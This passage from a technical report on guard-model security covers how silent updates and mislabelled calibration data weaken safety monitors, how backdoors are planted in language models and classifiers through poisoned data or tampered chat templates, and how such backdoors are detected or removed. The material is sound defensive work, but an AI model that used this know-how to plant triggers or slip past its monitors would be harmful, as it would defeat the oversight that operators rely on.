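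The method suits guard models because many of them put their verdict in a single token. An operator can send a fixed set of texts to the monitor every day and compare the scores with those on record. This tests the weights as well as the template, adapter and serving software, which pinning the weights does not cover. The method works less well with a model that returns only a label, because a small shift goes unnoticed until it flips a verdict. It can also miss a change that affects only texts unlike those in the set.

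*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) reports 524,419 changes to weight files in the histories of 52,227 language models, about 41% of all file changes. Only 3,471 of the models (6.6%) had a version number in their name, so users can rarely tell from a model's name that its weights have changed.

These figures do not show how many models changed silently after release. Ajibode and colleagues report that 33% of models had changed weight files, but the 33% is probably not a share of models, because their percentages for five kinds of file add up to exactly 100% even though one model can have changes of several kinds. Their average of 12 weight-file changes per affected model implies that about 43,700 models, or 84%, had such changes. A share that high suggests that the count includes first uploads.

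A few very active repositories also inflate the total. According to *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), some developers' software uploads the weights after every training step, while most models show little activity. Ajibode and colleagues assumed, without testing, that a model may behave differently when its weight file changes. The commit history on a guard model's page is a better guide to that model than any of these averages.

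Weight files with different version labels can also be identical. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied how the language model Pythia-2.8B develops during training, using copies of its weights that its developers had saved at successive stages. The study hashed every weight file before using it, found that files labelled as different stages were identical, and switched to a revision it had verified. Nothing in the paper suggests an attack, but without the hashes the study would have measured the same model several times and treated the results as coming from different stages. An operator could likewise install a guard model "upgrade" without noticing that it contains the old weights.

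### A harmless update that weakens a monitor

The following example is invented. An operator tests revision A of a guard model on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless texts. With the threshold τ at 0.70, the monitor catches 95 of the harmful texts and blocks 100 of the harmless ones. The publisher then releases revision B, which ranks texts in the same order but scores each of them 0.10 lower:

s_B(x) = s_A(x) − 0.10

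The operator has not pinned the model, so the monitor loads revision B at its next restart and keeps the old threshold.

| Revision and threshold | Harmful texts caught, of 100 | Harmless texts blocked, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A at 0.70 | 95 | 100 |
| B at 0.70 | 82 | 40 |
| B at 0.60 | 95 | 100 |

Under revision B, only texts that scored at least 0.80 under revision A reach the threshold. Thirteen harmful texts and 60 harmless ones had scored between 0.70 and 0.80, so the monitor now lets them through. Setting τ to 0.60 restores the first result exactly, because s_B(x) is at least 0.60 whenever s_A(x) is at least 0.70.

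After the update, the monitor misses 18 harmful texts instead of 5. It also raises 122 alerts instead of 195, and the share of correct alerts rises from 49% to 67%. Staff who review only blocked texts would see fewer false alarms and might conclude that the update had improved the model.

The fault comes from using revision B with a threshold chosen for revision A. It required no attacker, and revision B is as good a model as revision A. Real updates seldom shift every score equally, so a new threshold usually restores the old error rates only approximately.

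### Setting a threshold with calibration data

Operators use calibration data to choose the threshold, τ. Suppose an operator is willing to block 1% of harmless texts. The operator scores 1,000 harmless examples and sets τ to the tenth-highest score. If no scores tie, exactly ten examples reach the threshold. The exact scores of the other 990 don't affect τ as long as they are lower.

A threshold that rests on about ten scores is imprecise. If the examples are a random sample of the harmless traffic, the true false-positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 991, and in 95% of cases lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. At a million harmless texts a day, that means about 5,000 to 17,000 wrongly blocked texts. With 10,000 examples and τ at the hundredth score, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

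Many test sets are smaller than this. *BELLS-O* included 300 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive target would depend on just three scores. The leading Qwen3Guard model flagged none of them, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

A few wrong labels can also move the threshold a long way. Suppose ten of the 1,000 examples labeled harmless are actually harmful, and the guard model correctly gives them the ten highest scores. The procedure then sets τ at the lowest of those ten scores, above the score of every truly harmless example. The monitor will block very few harmless texts, but it will also miss every harmful text that scores below τ. This can happen by accident, since Shieldstral's developers found wrong labels in many public safety datasets. Someone with write access to the calibration set could also do it on purpose, without changing the guard model.

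A recorded hash of the calibration set shows whether the file has changed since someone checked it, but not whether the labels were right at the time. Restricting write access limits who can change the examples. If the set comes from a hub, as the calibration examples for master-chief-guardian-8b-v1 do, operators can pin it to a commit hash, as they would a model.

A second sample can reveal an error that was in the first set from the start. The operator draws another 1,000 harmless texts from a different source, has people check the labels, and counts how many reach the threshold. If nothing is wrong, the count will fall between 3 and 20 about 96% of the time. This range is wide, so one repeat of this size detects only large errors. The second sample should also include harmful texts, because a threshold that is too high reduces false positives, and an operator may welcome that result instead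 of investigating it.

### Calibration data for compressed models

Some compression methods also use calibration data, which is a set of example inputs. They run the examples through the full-size model, record how large its internal values become, and then round the weights so that the compressed model's results stay close to the original's on those examples. Simpler methods round the weights without any examples.

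The choice of calibration examples affects where compression errors fall. If a developer compresses a guard model using only polite English questions, the software has no information about how rounding affects the model's handling of threats or Turkish text. The compressed model could match the original on ordinary traffic but do worse on the texts it is meant to catch.

An operator who compresses a guard model can keep the examples and their hash with the compressed model so that others can repeat the process, but one who downloads a compressed copy often does not know which examples its maker used. Either way, compression can shift the scores much as revision B did, so the operator has to set the threshold again on the compressed model. This should be done with different examples from those used in the compression, because the model may be unusually accurate on texts it was fitted to.

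### The case against pinning

Pinning blocks good changes as well as bad ones. If a publisher fixes a weakness in a guard model, operators who have pinned the old revision don't get the fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that software developers who build on open-weight models inherit those models' flaws, and that publishers cannot guarantee that users will adopt updates. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, can correct it for everyone at once.

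Developers seem to leave models in place for a long time. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied 323 open-source projects and found that the set of models changed between consecutive releases in 406 of 2,814 cases (14%). The projects changed their software libraries about three times as often. They also tended to add new models alongside old ones rather than replace them. A pin that nobody is responsible for reviewing could therefore stay in place for years.

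An operator can avoid neglected pins without updating automatically by pinning every part and reviewing the pins on a schedule, for example monthly for software and quarterly for the guard model. Software needs more frequent reviews because researchers keep finding flaws in old versions that let attackers run code. A weight file in safetensors format does not become dangerous in this way, although the model may become less effective as people invent new jailbreaks.

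Waiting before installing a new release gives others time to discover tampering. A one-week wait would have avoided the malicious releases of Guardrails AI in May and LiteLLM in March, because PyPI quarantined both within hours. Waiting helps less with altered weights, since they may show no symptoms that other users would notice.

The delay leaves systems vulnerable for longer when a release fixes a security flaw, so operators need a faster route for urgent fixes. Even so, updating on a regular schedule can install a fix sooner than waiting for a public warning, as it would have with the June flaw in Transformers.

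### Acceptance tests

Before changing a pin, the operator can run the old and new revisions on the same labelled texts and look at each verdict that differs. Totals can hide these differences. If the new revision catches five texts that the old one missed and misses five that the old one caught, the totals are equal, but the five new misses may all be threats of violence. In the invented example, the comparison would show that 13 harmful texts changed from blocked to allowed and none changed the other way. Every score would also be 0.10 lower, which suggests adjusting the threshold.

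The operator first uses the calibration data to set a threshold for the new revision, then measures the error rates on separate test texts. On the calibration data, the false-positive rate would look right because the operator chose the threshold to produce it. The operator also has to decide beforehand what would count as a failure, such as a rise of more than two percentage points in missed threats, because it is tempting to excuse a bad result once the new revision is ready to install.

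At least some of the test texts should be private. A publisher may have trained the new revision on public test sets, which would make the model score better on them than on real traffic. An attacker who knew the texts could also make a tampered model handle them correctly.

If the new revision passes, the operator records its commit hash together with the threshold, the template and the software versions used in the test, so that a later rollback can restore them all together. If the operator restored revision A but left the threshold at 0.60, the monitor would catch at least as many harmful texts as before, but it would also block every harmless text that revision A scores between 0.60 and 0.70.

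## Detectors with hidden backdoors

A guard model with a backdoor can pass an acceptance test, because it gives the wrong verdict only on texts that contain the attacker's trigger. If g(x) is a clean guard model's verdict on a text x, the backdoored version returns

g′(x) = "safe" if x contains the trigger, and g(x) otherwise

An attacker who wants to disrupt a service could plant the reverse, a trigger that makes the model label harmless texts "unsafe".

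A monitor might miss a threat of violence for reasons other than a backdoor. The last column of the table assumes that the operator still has a clean copy of the revision it tested, with the original threshold.

| Cause | Example | Does the clean copy catch the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The model misses a sarcastic threat, as it does with similar threats from other people | No |
| Evasion | The sender rewords a threat until an unaltered model lets it through | No |
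| Drift | An honest update lowers every score, and a threat that used to reach the threshold now falls just short | Yes |
| Backdoor | The model blocks a threat but passes the same threat when the text also contains the trigger | Yes |

Drift and backdoors look alike in the last column, but drift usually shifts many scores a little, while a backdoor changes a few completely.

Finding a trigger does not prove that anyone planted it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on backdoors called TrojAI. In its *Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe "natural" trojans, which models acquire by learning false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker who finds such a shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger.

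### From language models to guard models

Most backdoor experiments use general language models, which developers also use to build guard models. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest study of how much poisoned data a backdoor requires, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

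The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training data. The attacker does not need to poison a fixed share of the data, so a large dataset gives less protection than one might expect. If 250 examples were also enough to backdoor Shieldstral, which Souly and colleagues did not test, the attacker would need to poison only one example in 216,000.

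Other kinds of poisoning work differently. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make an attack stronger. A small language model trained only on their poisoned examples never answered in German. When they added clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German in 72% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present.

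Success with gibberish or German replies is easy to measure but does not guarantee success with other behaviours or models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks under uniform conditions. One attack that earlier work had reported as nearly perfect on larger models failed entirely on models with one to four billion parameters.

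An attacker can also put a backdoor in the chat template without changing the weights. Pillar Security, a security company, tested this with researchers from Fujitsu on 18 language models, none of them guard models. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports that average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present and did not change when it was absent. The results varied by less than 5% across four serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang. The tampered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face.

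A guard model's template can be tampered with in the same way, but it is short enough to read. Fogel recommends comparing templates with the publisher's originals, which is far easier than looking for a backdoor among billions of weights.

Text classifiers built from language models are closer to guard models. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) poisoned two seven-billion-parameter models on five classification tasks, including recognizing toxic comments. The classifiers were right on 84% to 97% of clean texts, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little reason for suspicion. When the trigger was present, they gave the attacker's chosen label at least 98.7% of the time.

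*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning a small share of a guard model's training data could make the model misjudge inputs chosen by the attacker.

### What testing can prove

Suppose an operator tests a guard model on 3,000 harmful texts and it catches all of them. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the operator sets this probability to 5% and solves

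(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001

If the model misses none of 3,000 test texts, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 0.1% of such texts. For n texts without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n, so 300 texts give about 1% and 30,000 give about 0.01%.

The calculation treats the 3,000 texts as a random sample, so the bound applies only to texts like those in the test, not to texts containing an unknown trigger. A model that missed every text containing the trigger would get the same perfect result if the trigger never appeared in the test.

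Larger samples help only if the trigger occurs in them. If one in a million harmful texts contains the trigger, a sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The operator would need roughly three million harmful texts to raise that chance to 95%. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in normal traffic, and then no sample of past traffic will reveal it.

### Screening the training data

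The defences against backdoors require different kinds of access, and an operator who downloads a finished guard model can use only some of them.

| Defence | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Screening training data | The full training set, which usually only the publisher has |
| Searching for triggers | The model's weights |
| Inspecting internal activity | The weights, and a way to watch the model as it reads each text |
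| Checking explanations | A model that explains its verdicts, and some clean examples |
| Comparing with a second model | A second model that does not have the same backdoor |
| Retraining | The weights, suitable data and enough computing power |

Screening removes suspicious examples before training. It can catch crude poisoning, such as harmful texts with a "safe" label, but a few hundred bad examples among millions are hard to find. Some poisoned examples also look harmless. In the German experiment, the training data contained no German words, so a search for German would have found nothing to remove.

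Clarke and colleagues also show why testing a suspicious dataset alone can mislead. A developer who trained a trial model only on the poisoned examples would have seen no German and might have approved the data. The backdoor appeared only after the examples were mixed into a larger, cleaner dataset. Guard-model developers routinely combine datasets this way, so they need to test the model trained on the final mixture as well as each source.

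### Searching for triggers

A trigger search looks for inputs that would activate a backdoor in a finished model. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, ahead of looking for statistical oddities in the weights, which worked best on small models. But they conclude that large language models accept too many inputs for the traditional methods to be practical.

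A scanner from Microsoft narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger by getting the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner looks for recurring strings in that text, ranks them by their effect on the model's internal activity and output, and tests whether the top candidates change the model's behaviour. It does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because altered versions often work too.

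In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed sentence and five of six backdoored to produce insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). Detection varied between model families, from all 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to four of six versions of a small Qwen model.

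Overall, the scanner missed six of 47 backdoored models, or about 13%. Suppose an operator initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a guard model has a backdoor of the kind tested. If the scanner finds nothing and never raises false alarms, that chance falls to

0.01 × 0.13 / (0.01 × 0.13 + 0.99) ≈ 0.13%

or about 1 in 760. The improvement is real but depends on the backdoor resembling those in the experiment. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and warn that the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context.

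The researchers did not test the scanner on guard models. These could be easier to scan because an operator already knows the most likely goal of an attack, which is to have harmful texts marked "safe", and can check whether a candidate string does that. But they could also be harder to scan, because one of the scanner's signals is that a trigger makes the output less varied, and the output of a guard model that answers only "yes" or "no" already varies little. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

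### Inspecting activity and explanations

A trigger can leave traces inside the model even when its output looks normal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched language when a trigger appeared. Internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But some of these features did not control the language switch, so turning off the features that respond to a trigger may not disable the backdoor.

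*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes scored above 99% at recognising when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Some did so without being trained on examples that contained the trigger.

These methods can recognise a trigger when it arrives but do not find it in advance. An operator would have to run them on live traffic, which is possible with downloaded weights but usually not with a hosted guard model. The high scores also come from models that researchers had backdoored themselves, so they knew which prompts to count as triggered.

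Liu and Zou found a check that does not require access to the weights. They ask the classifier for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then measure how closely the summary matches the input. A backdoor may change the label without producing a matching explanation. The operator first runs 256 clean examples through the classifier to find the normal range of match scores, then sends any input that scores below that range for review.

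On toxic comments, only 1.3% to 1.9% of triggered texts got past this check with the attacker's label, and the check flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts. Its weakest result was on news topics, where about half of the triggered texts got through for one combination of model and attack. In a separate test on news topics, where the backdoor also manipulated the explanations, a more elaborate version of the check let 46% to 63% of attacks through, even with a cut-off that flagged 10% of clean texts. Liu and Zou consider this too unreliable for automatic blocking.

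This approach could work with guard models that explain their verdicts, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, but not with models that return only a score.

### Comparing with a second model

Operators can compare a suspect model's internal activity, as well as its verdicts, with another model's. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most when the backdoor is active.

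The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of prompts. For each group they compute

z = (s − μ) / σ

where s is the group's average disagreement, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the disagreement on ordinary prompts. In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger stood out, with z between about 7 and 205.

An auditor who does not know the trigger has to rely on related prompts. For one backdoor triggered by a particular subject, two related groups had z-scores of 6.1 and 2.7, which might have led an auditor to the trigger. Examining the top 5% of groups would mean reading about 26 of them. The method gives little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects.

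The second model also must not have the same backdoor, which it might have inherited if both models were built on the same weights. Using an unrelated model avoids this risk but introduces more harmless differences. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters, and they caution that a clean result does not prove a model has no backdoor.

### Retraining a suspect model

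Defenders can try to remove a backdoor by retraining the model, even if they haven't found the backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training some backdoored models on clean data, which slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the language of the output. The rate of decline depended on how the poisoned data had originally entered training. This is consistent with the German experiment, where the clean and poisoned examples were in the same training set, because clean data can help a model learn a backdoor during the original training and still weaken it later.

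Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Earlier work by Anthropic found that several kinds failed to do so, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, one kind made backdoors harder to detect. More specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that training the model to resist disturbances to its internal activity improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

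A method that removes one backdoor may fail on another. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks made during another. They also found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so an operator who retrains a guard model has to repeat the acceptance test. Reese and colleagues consider removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem. If the operator has a trustworthy earlier revision, going back to it is safer than repairing the suspect one.

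### The undetectability theorem

For some backdoors, no practical amount of testing will help. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that someone who supplies a classifier can hide a backdoor that lets them change its answer on any input by altering the input slightly. They imagine a tester who can submit inputs to both the honest classifier f and the backdoored classifier f′, but cannot look inside either. For every efficient tester,

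Pr[the tester finds an x for which f(x) ≠ f′(x)] is negligible

"Efficient" means that the tester's running time is at most some polynomial in n, the length of the attacker's secret key. "Negligible" means that, for every constant c, the probability is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

So even an operator with a clean copy of the guard model could compare the two models' verdicts on any feasible number of texts without finding a difference. The comparison becomes useful once the attacker has sent a triggered text, because the operator can run that text through both models.

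The proof relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that others can check the signature but not forge it. Finding an input on which the two classifiers differ would mean forging a signature. The result therefore holds if a secure signature scheme exists, as most cryptographers assume.

This first result applies to any classifier, but it does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can read the weights and code. A second result gives that guarantee, but only for certain simple networks with a layer of random weights. It depends on more specific mathematical problems being hard to solve, including one related to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Guard models such as Granite Guardian are far more complex, so the second result does not show that backdoors in them can escape inspection.

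Advances in 2026 have not overturned the first result. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The theorem does not assume this hypothesis. It assumes that forgery takes more than polynomial time, which can be true even if 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also found weaknesses in cryptography. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the problems behind the second result. The first result would still hold if one signature scheme were broken, as long as another remained secure.

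Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed how to do this for some tasks by never relying on the model's answer to the suspicious input itself. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function h, because then

h(x) = h(x + r) − h(r)

for any r. The defender picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. With a suitable choice of r, neither question is likely to contain the trigger, even if x does. Repeating this with new values of r and combining the results reduces the effect of the model's ordinary errors.

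The guarantee requires the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a function close to a linear or polynomial one. Nobody knows of such a pattern for judging whether a text is harmful, and adding random numbers to a sentence does not produce another sentence. Rewording each text before scoring it might destroy some triggers, but the theorem does not cover this.

### Backdoored guard models outside research

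There is no known public report of a backdoored guard model outside research. The closest cases are the malicious chat templates found on Hugging Face in November 2026, but those belonged to ordinary language models and were designed to take over machines. Fogel, writing in February, did not establish how common tampered templates were.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none exist. A stolen credential or a cryptocurrency miner leaves signs that investigators know how to look for. A backdoored guard model would let through a few harmful texts, and its operator would probably attribute these misses to ordinary error or evasion.

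## Hashes, signatures and provenance records

No test can rule out every backdoor, but an operator can check where a guard model's files came from and whether anyone has changed them. These checks support three separate claims. Integrity means nobody has altered a file since its hash was recorded. Authenticity means the file comes from the publisher whose name is on it. Provenance means the publisher made the file from the stated materials and in the stated way.

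For Granite Guardian, integrity would mean that the weights are the ones the operator tested, authenticity would mean that IBM released them, and provenance would mean that IBM trained them on the datasets it lists. A guard model could meet all three conditions and still give wrong verdicts.

| Tool | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Integrity | Whether the file was right when someone recorded the hash |
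| Signature | Integrity and authenticity | Whether the signer's file was sound, and whether someone had stolen the signer's key or login |
| Provenance record | Provenance, if the operator trusts whoever signed the record | Whether an attacker had already compromised the build or training |
| Component list | Part of provenance: what went into the file | Whether the list is complete and true |

Only a signature from the publisher is evidence that a release is authentic. Some package indexes sign every file they receive. This protects users from a tampered mirror site, but a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

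### How model signing works

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and other files. Signing with Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services, takes five steps.

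1. The publisher's software computes a hash hᵢ = H(fᵢ) of every file fᵢ in the model's folder. H is usually SHA-256, which gives a 256-bit result whatever the size of the file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest M.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key k, giving σ = Sign(k, M), and saves M and σ together in a small separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
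4. It records the signing in a public log to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them.
5. The operator's software computes the hashes again, compares them with M, checks σ with the matching public key, and checks that the signer is the one the operator expected.

If an attacker changes one weight or one word of the chat template, that file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker edits the manifest too, its signature fails verification.

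Publishers can sign with a long-lived key or a company certificate, but then they have to protect the key for years. Sigstore avoids this by having the publisher log in with an ordinary account and issuing a short-lived certificate that links the account to a temporary signing key (Google, 2025).

Outsiders can see every signing in the public log. According to Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the verifying software checks for proof that the signature is in the log, and publishers should watch the log for uses of their identity. If a thief signed a model as IBM, IBM could find an entry it had not made, but the log would not stop anyone from installing the model before then.

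The identity check in the last step is easy to neglect. An attacker can validly sign a fake model with their own account. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, therefore has users decide which identities they trust before they check any signature. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, IBM tells users to require a particular IBM email address and IBM's own login service. From Granite 5.0 on, IBM uses a company certificate and publishes the fingerprints that users should see.

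Operators also need a reliable copy of the publisher's key or certificate. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has users download the certificate from the same service as the models, so an intruder who controlled that service might replace both. Saving the certificate once and comparing later downloads with it reduces this risk. LiteLLM, which began signing its container images after the March attack, recommends fetching its public key from one fixed commit for a similar reason.

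A signature protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on deployments that signed only some files, such as the weights, and left templates and metadata open to later edits. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack, but the paper describes this as rare on open model hubs. The OpenSSF format makes signing the whole bundle easier because its manifest can include every file. The check will then fail if an operator has copied an adapter into the folder, so operators need to verify the bundle before adding anything.

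### Build records and component lists

A manifest does not record how the publisher made the files. A publisher can record that in an attestation, which SLSA's *Software attestations* defines as an authenticated statement about a piece of software. in-toto, an open-source project, maintains a common format for these statements. Each statement identifies files by their hashes and includes a "predicate", which holds the information specific to the claim. The developer ralphbean points out that a model signature, a build record and a component list can all use this format, each with a different predicate.

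SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines for build records and the systems that produce them. A build record gives the source repository, the commit and the automated job that built the file. At Level 1 the record only has to exist. At Level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it, and at Level 3 that service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing secrets away from the build steps. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate track for how source code is written and reviewed.

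PyPI's records usually prove less than this. Nesbitt found that PyPI's standard publishing tool attaches a statement of which automated job uploaded the file, instead of a SLSA build record. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) calls this "publish provenance". An operator who installs Guardrails AI or LiteLLM could confirm from this record which project's job uploaded a package, but not how that job built it.

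A full record for a guard model would also have to cover its training: the base weights, every dataset, the training code and any later compression. But *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) found that none of the specifications it examined requires publishers to tie a compressed model to the calibration data used to make it.

A component list, often called a bill of materials, is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a product. For software it lists packages and versions, and for a model it can also list base models, datasets and licences. If someone found poisoned examples in the hh-rlhf dataset, an operator with such lists could search them for every guard model trained on it instead of reading each model card.

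Software can also enforce rules based on the list. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) set up a group of servers to check a model's component list before running it. The servers refused a correctly signed model because of its licence. An operator could write a similar rule to block models that use a particular dataset or base model, but it would depend on the publisher having listed everything.

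### Who signs, and how many

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and says it was the first major model hub to do so. Signed models carry a badge. One of them is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users check against NVIDIA's certificate. The signature is evidence that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the weights match Meta's release.

IBM has promoted signing as a selling point since Granite 4.0 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*), though it still calls the feature experimental. IBM's page describes signatures for its Granite language models but does not say whether Granite Guardian is signed, so operators should check the guard model's repository for a signature file.

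Google's hub, Kaggle, has prototyped a more automatic approach. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the hub signs each model during upload under the uploader's account, checks the signature itself and displays the result. Publishers don't have to learn anything new, but an attacker who steals an account can also have uploads signed automatically.

Hugging Face lets developers sign their commits, which helps to prove who made an edit (*Signing commits with GPG*). Since June 2026 it has also let automated build systems publish models without a stored password or token (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). PyPI calls its version "trusted publishing". This approach removes the need for the kind of long-lived credential that attackers took from LiteLLM's pipeline, but an attacker who controls the build job can still publish.

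No count of signed models on Hugging Face is publicly known. The available figures are for software.

| What was counted | Share with a signature or attestation |
|---|---|
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| 5.9 billion code commits in a worldwide collection | 17.6% |
| 869,437 commits on GitHub | 33.3% |
| The 399,520 of those that users pushed themselves | 9.7% |

The first row comes from PyPI (2025), the second from *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) and the last two from *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025). The GitHub study's last count excludes commits made by bots or through GitHub's website, which signs them automatically. They accounted for 250,722 (87%) of the 289,308 correctly signed commits.

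Automation also explains much of the PyPI figure. Slightly more than 20% of uploads used trusted publishing, and the standard tool for it adds an attestation by default. Signing seems to spread where a service does it for the developer, which favours Kaggle's approach over asking publishers to sign by hand. None of these figures measures how many users check a signature before installing something.

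Three official documents recommend such checks, though all are advisory. NIST's 2024 secure-development profile for generative AI (SP 800-218A) advises organisations to verify the integrity, provenance and security of any model they acquire before using it. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad, recommends digital signatures and checksums to confirm each artifact's origin and integrity. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the NSA, CISA and their partners, extends the advice to datasets, recommending signed revisions and an append-only record of changes.

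### The controls against known attacks

The next table applies four controls to the attacks on hubs and packages, and to a hypothetical case in which someone plants a backdoor in a guard model before its real publisher signs it. The entries are inferred from how each attack worked and have not been tested. "Pinned hash" means a hash recorded before the attack.

| Attack | Pinned hash | Publisher signature | Build provenance | Scanning |
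|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | Yes, if the hash came from OpenAI's real repository. No help to someone who found the fake first | Yes, if OpenAI signed the model and the operator required OpenAI's identity | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the scanner read the scripts as well as the weights |
| Guardrails AI 0.10.1 | Yes, for anyone pinned to an earlier version | Only if the signing key was out of reach of the stolen token | Only if the installer required a record and the attacker could not run the real release job | Yes, for anyone who waited a few hours before installing |
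| LiteLLM, March | Yes, as above | Only if the key was outside the environment that the malicious scanner could read | Yes, if the installer required a record from LiteLLM's pipeline, which the attackers bypassed | Yes, after a short wait |
| LiteLLM, October | Yes, as above | No. LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious release | No. A record would have pointed to the real pipeline | Perhaps, after a wait |
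| Reused account name | Yes. The old commit does not exist in the new repository | Yes, if the original publisher signed and the identity does not depend on the account name | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the new files contain recognisable malware |
| Malicious chat template | Yes, if the pin covers the template and predates the edit | Yes, if the signature covers the template and the signer did not make the edit | Yes, if the record covers the template and the real build did not produce the edit | Yes, if the scanner reads templates |
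| Backdoor planted before signing | No. The pin preserves the backdoor | No. The publisher signs it in good faith | Seldom. It may help to trace the cause afterwards | Perhaps, with a backdoor scanner. A malware scanner finds nothing |

Pinning works well against attacks on existing users because most of these attacks depended on users accepting a new file. It doesn't help users choose the first file or decide whether to accept an update. Publisher signatures can help with both, so they are worth using even where a pin would have stopped the attack.

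If a hub signs models under an account name, someone who registers that name after its owner leaves might obtain the same identity. npm had a related weakness. Nesbitt reports that its publishing permissions identified a repository by name instead of by its permanent ID number, and that npm now cancels permissions nobody validates within 48 hours.

### When an attacker signs as the publisher

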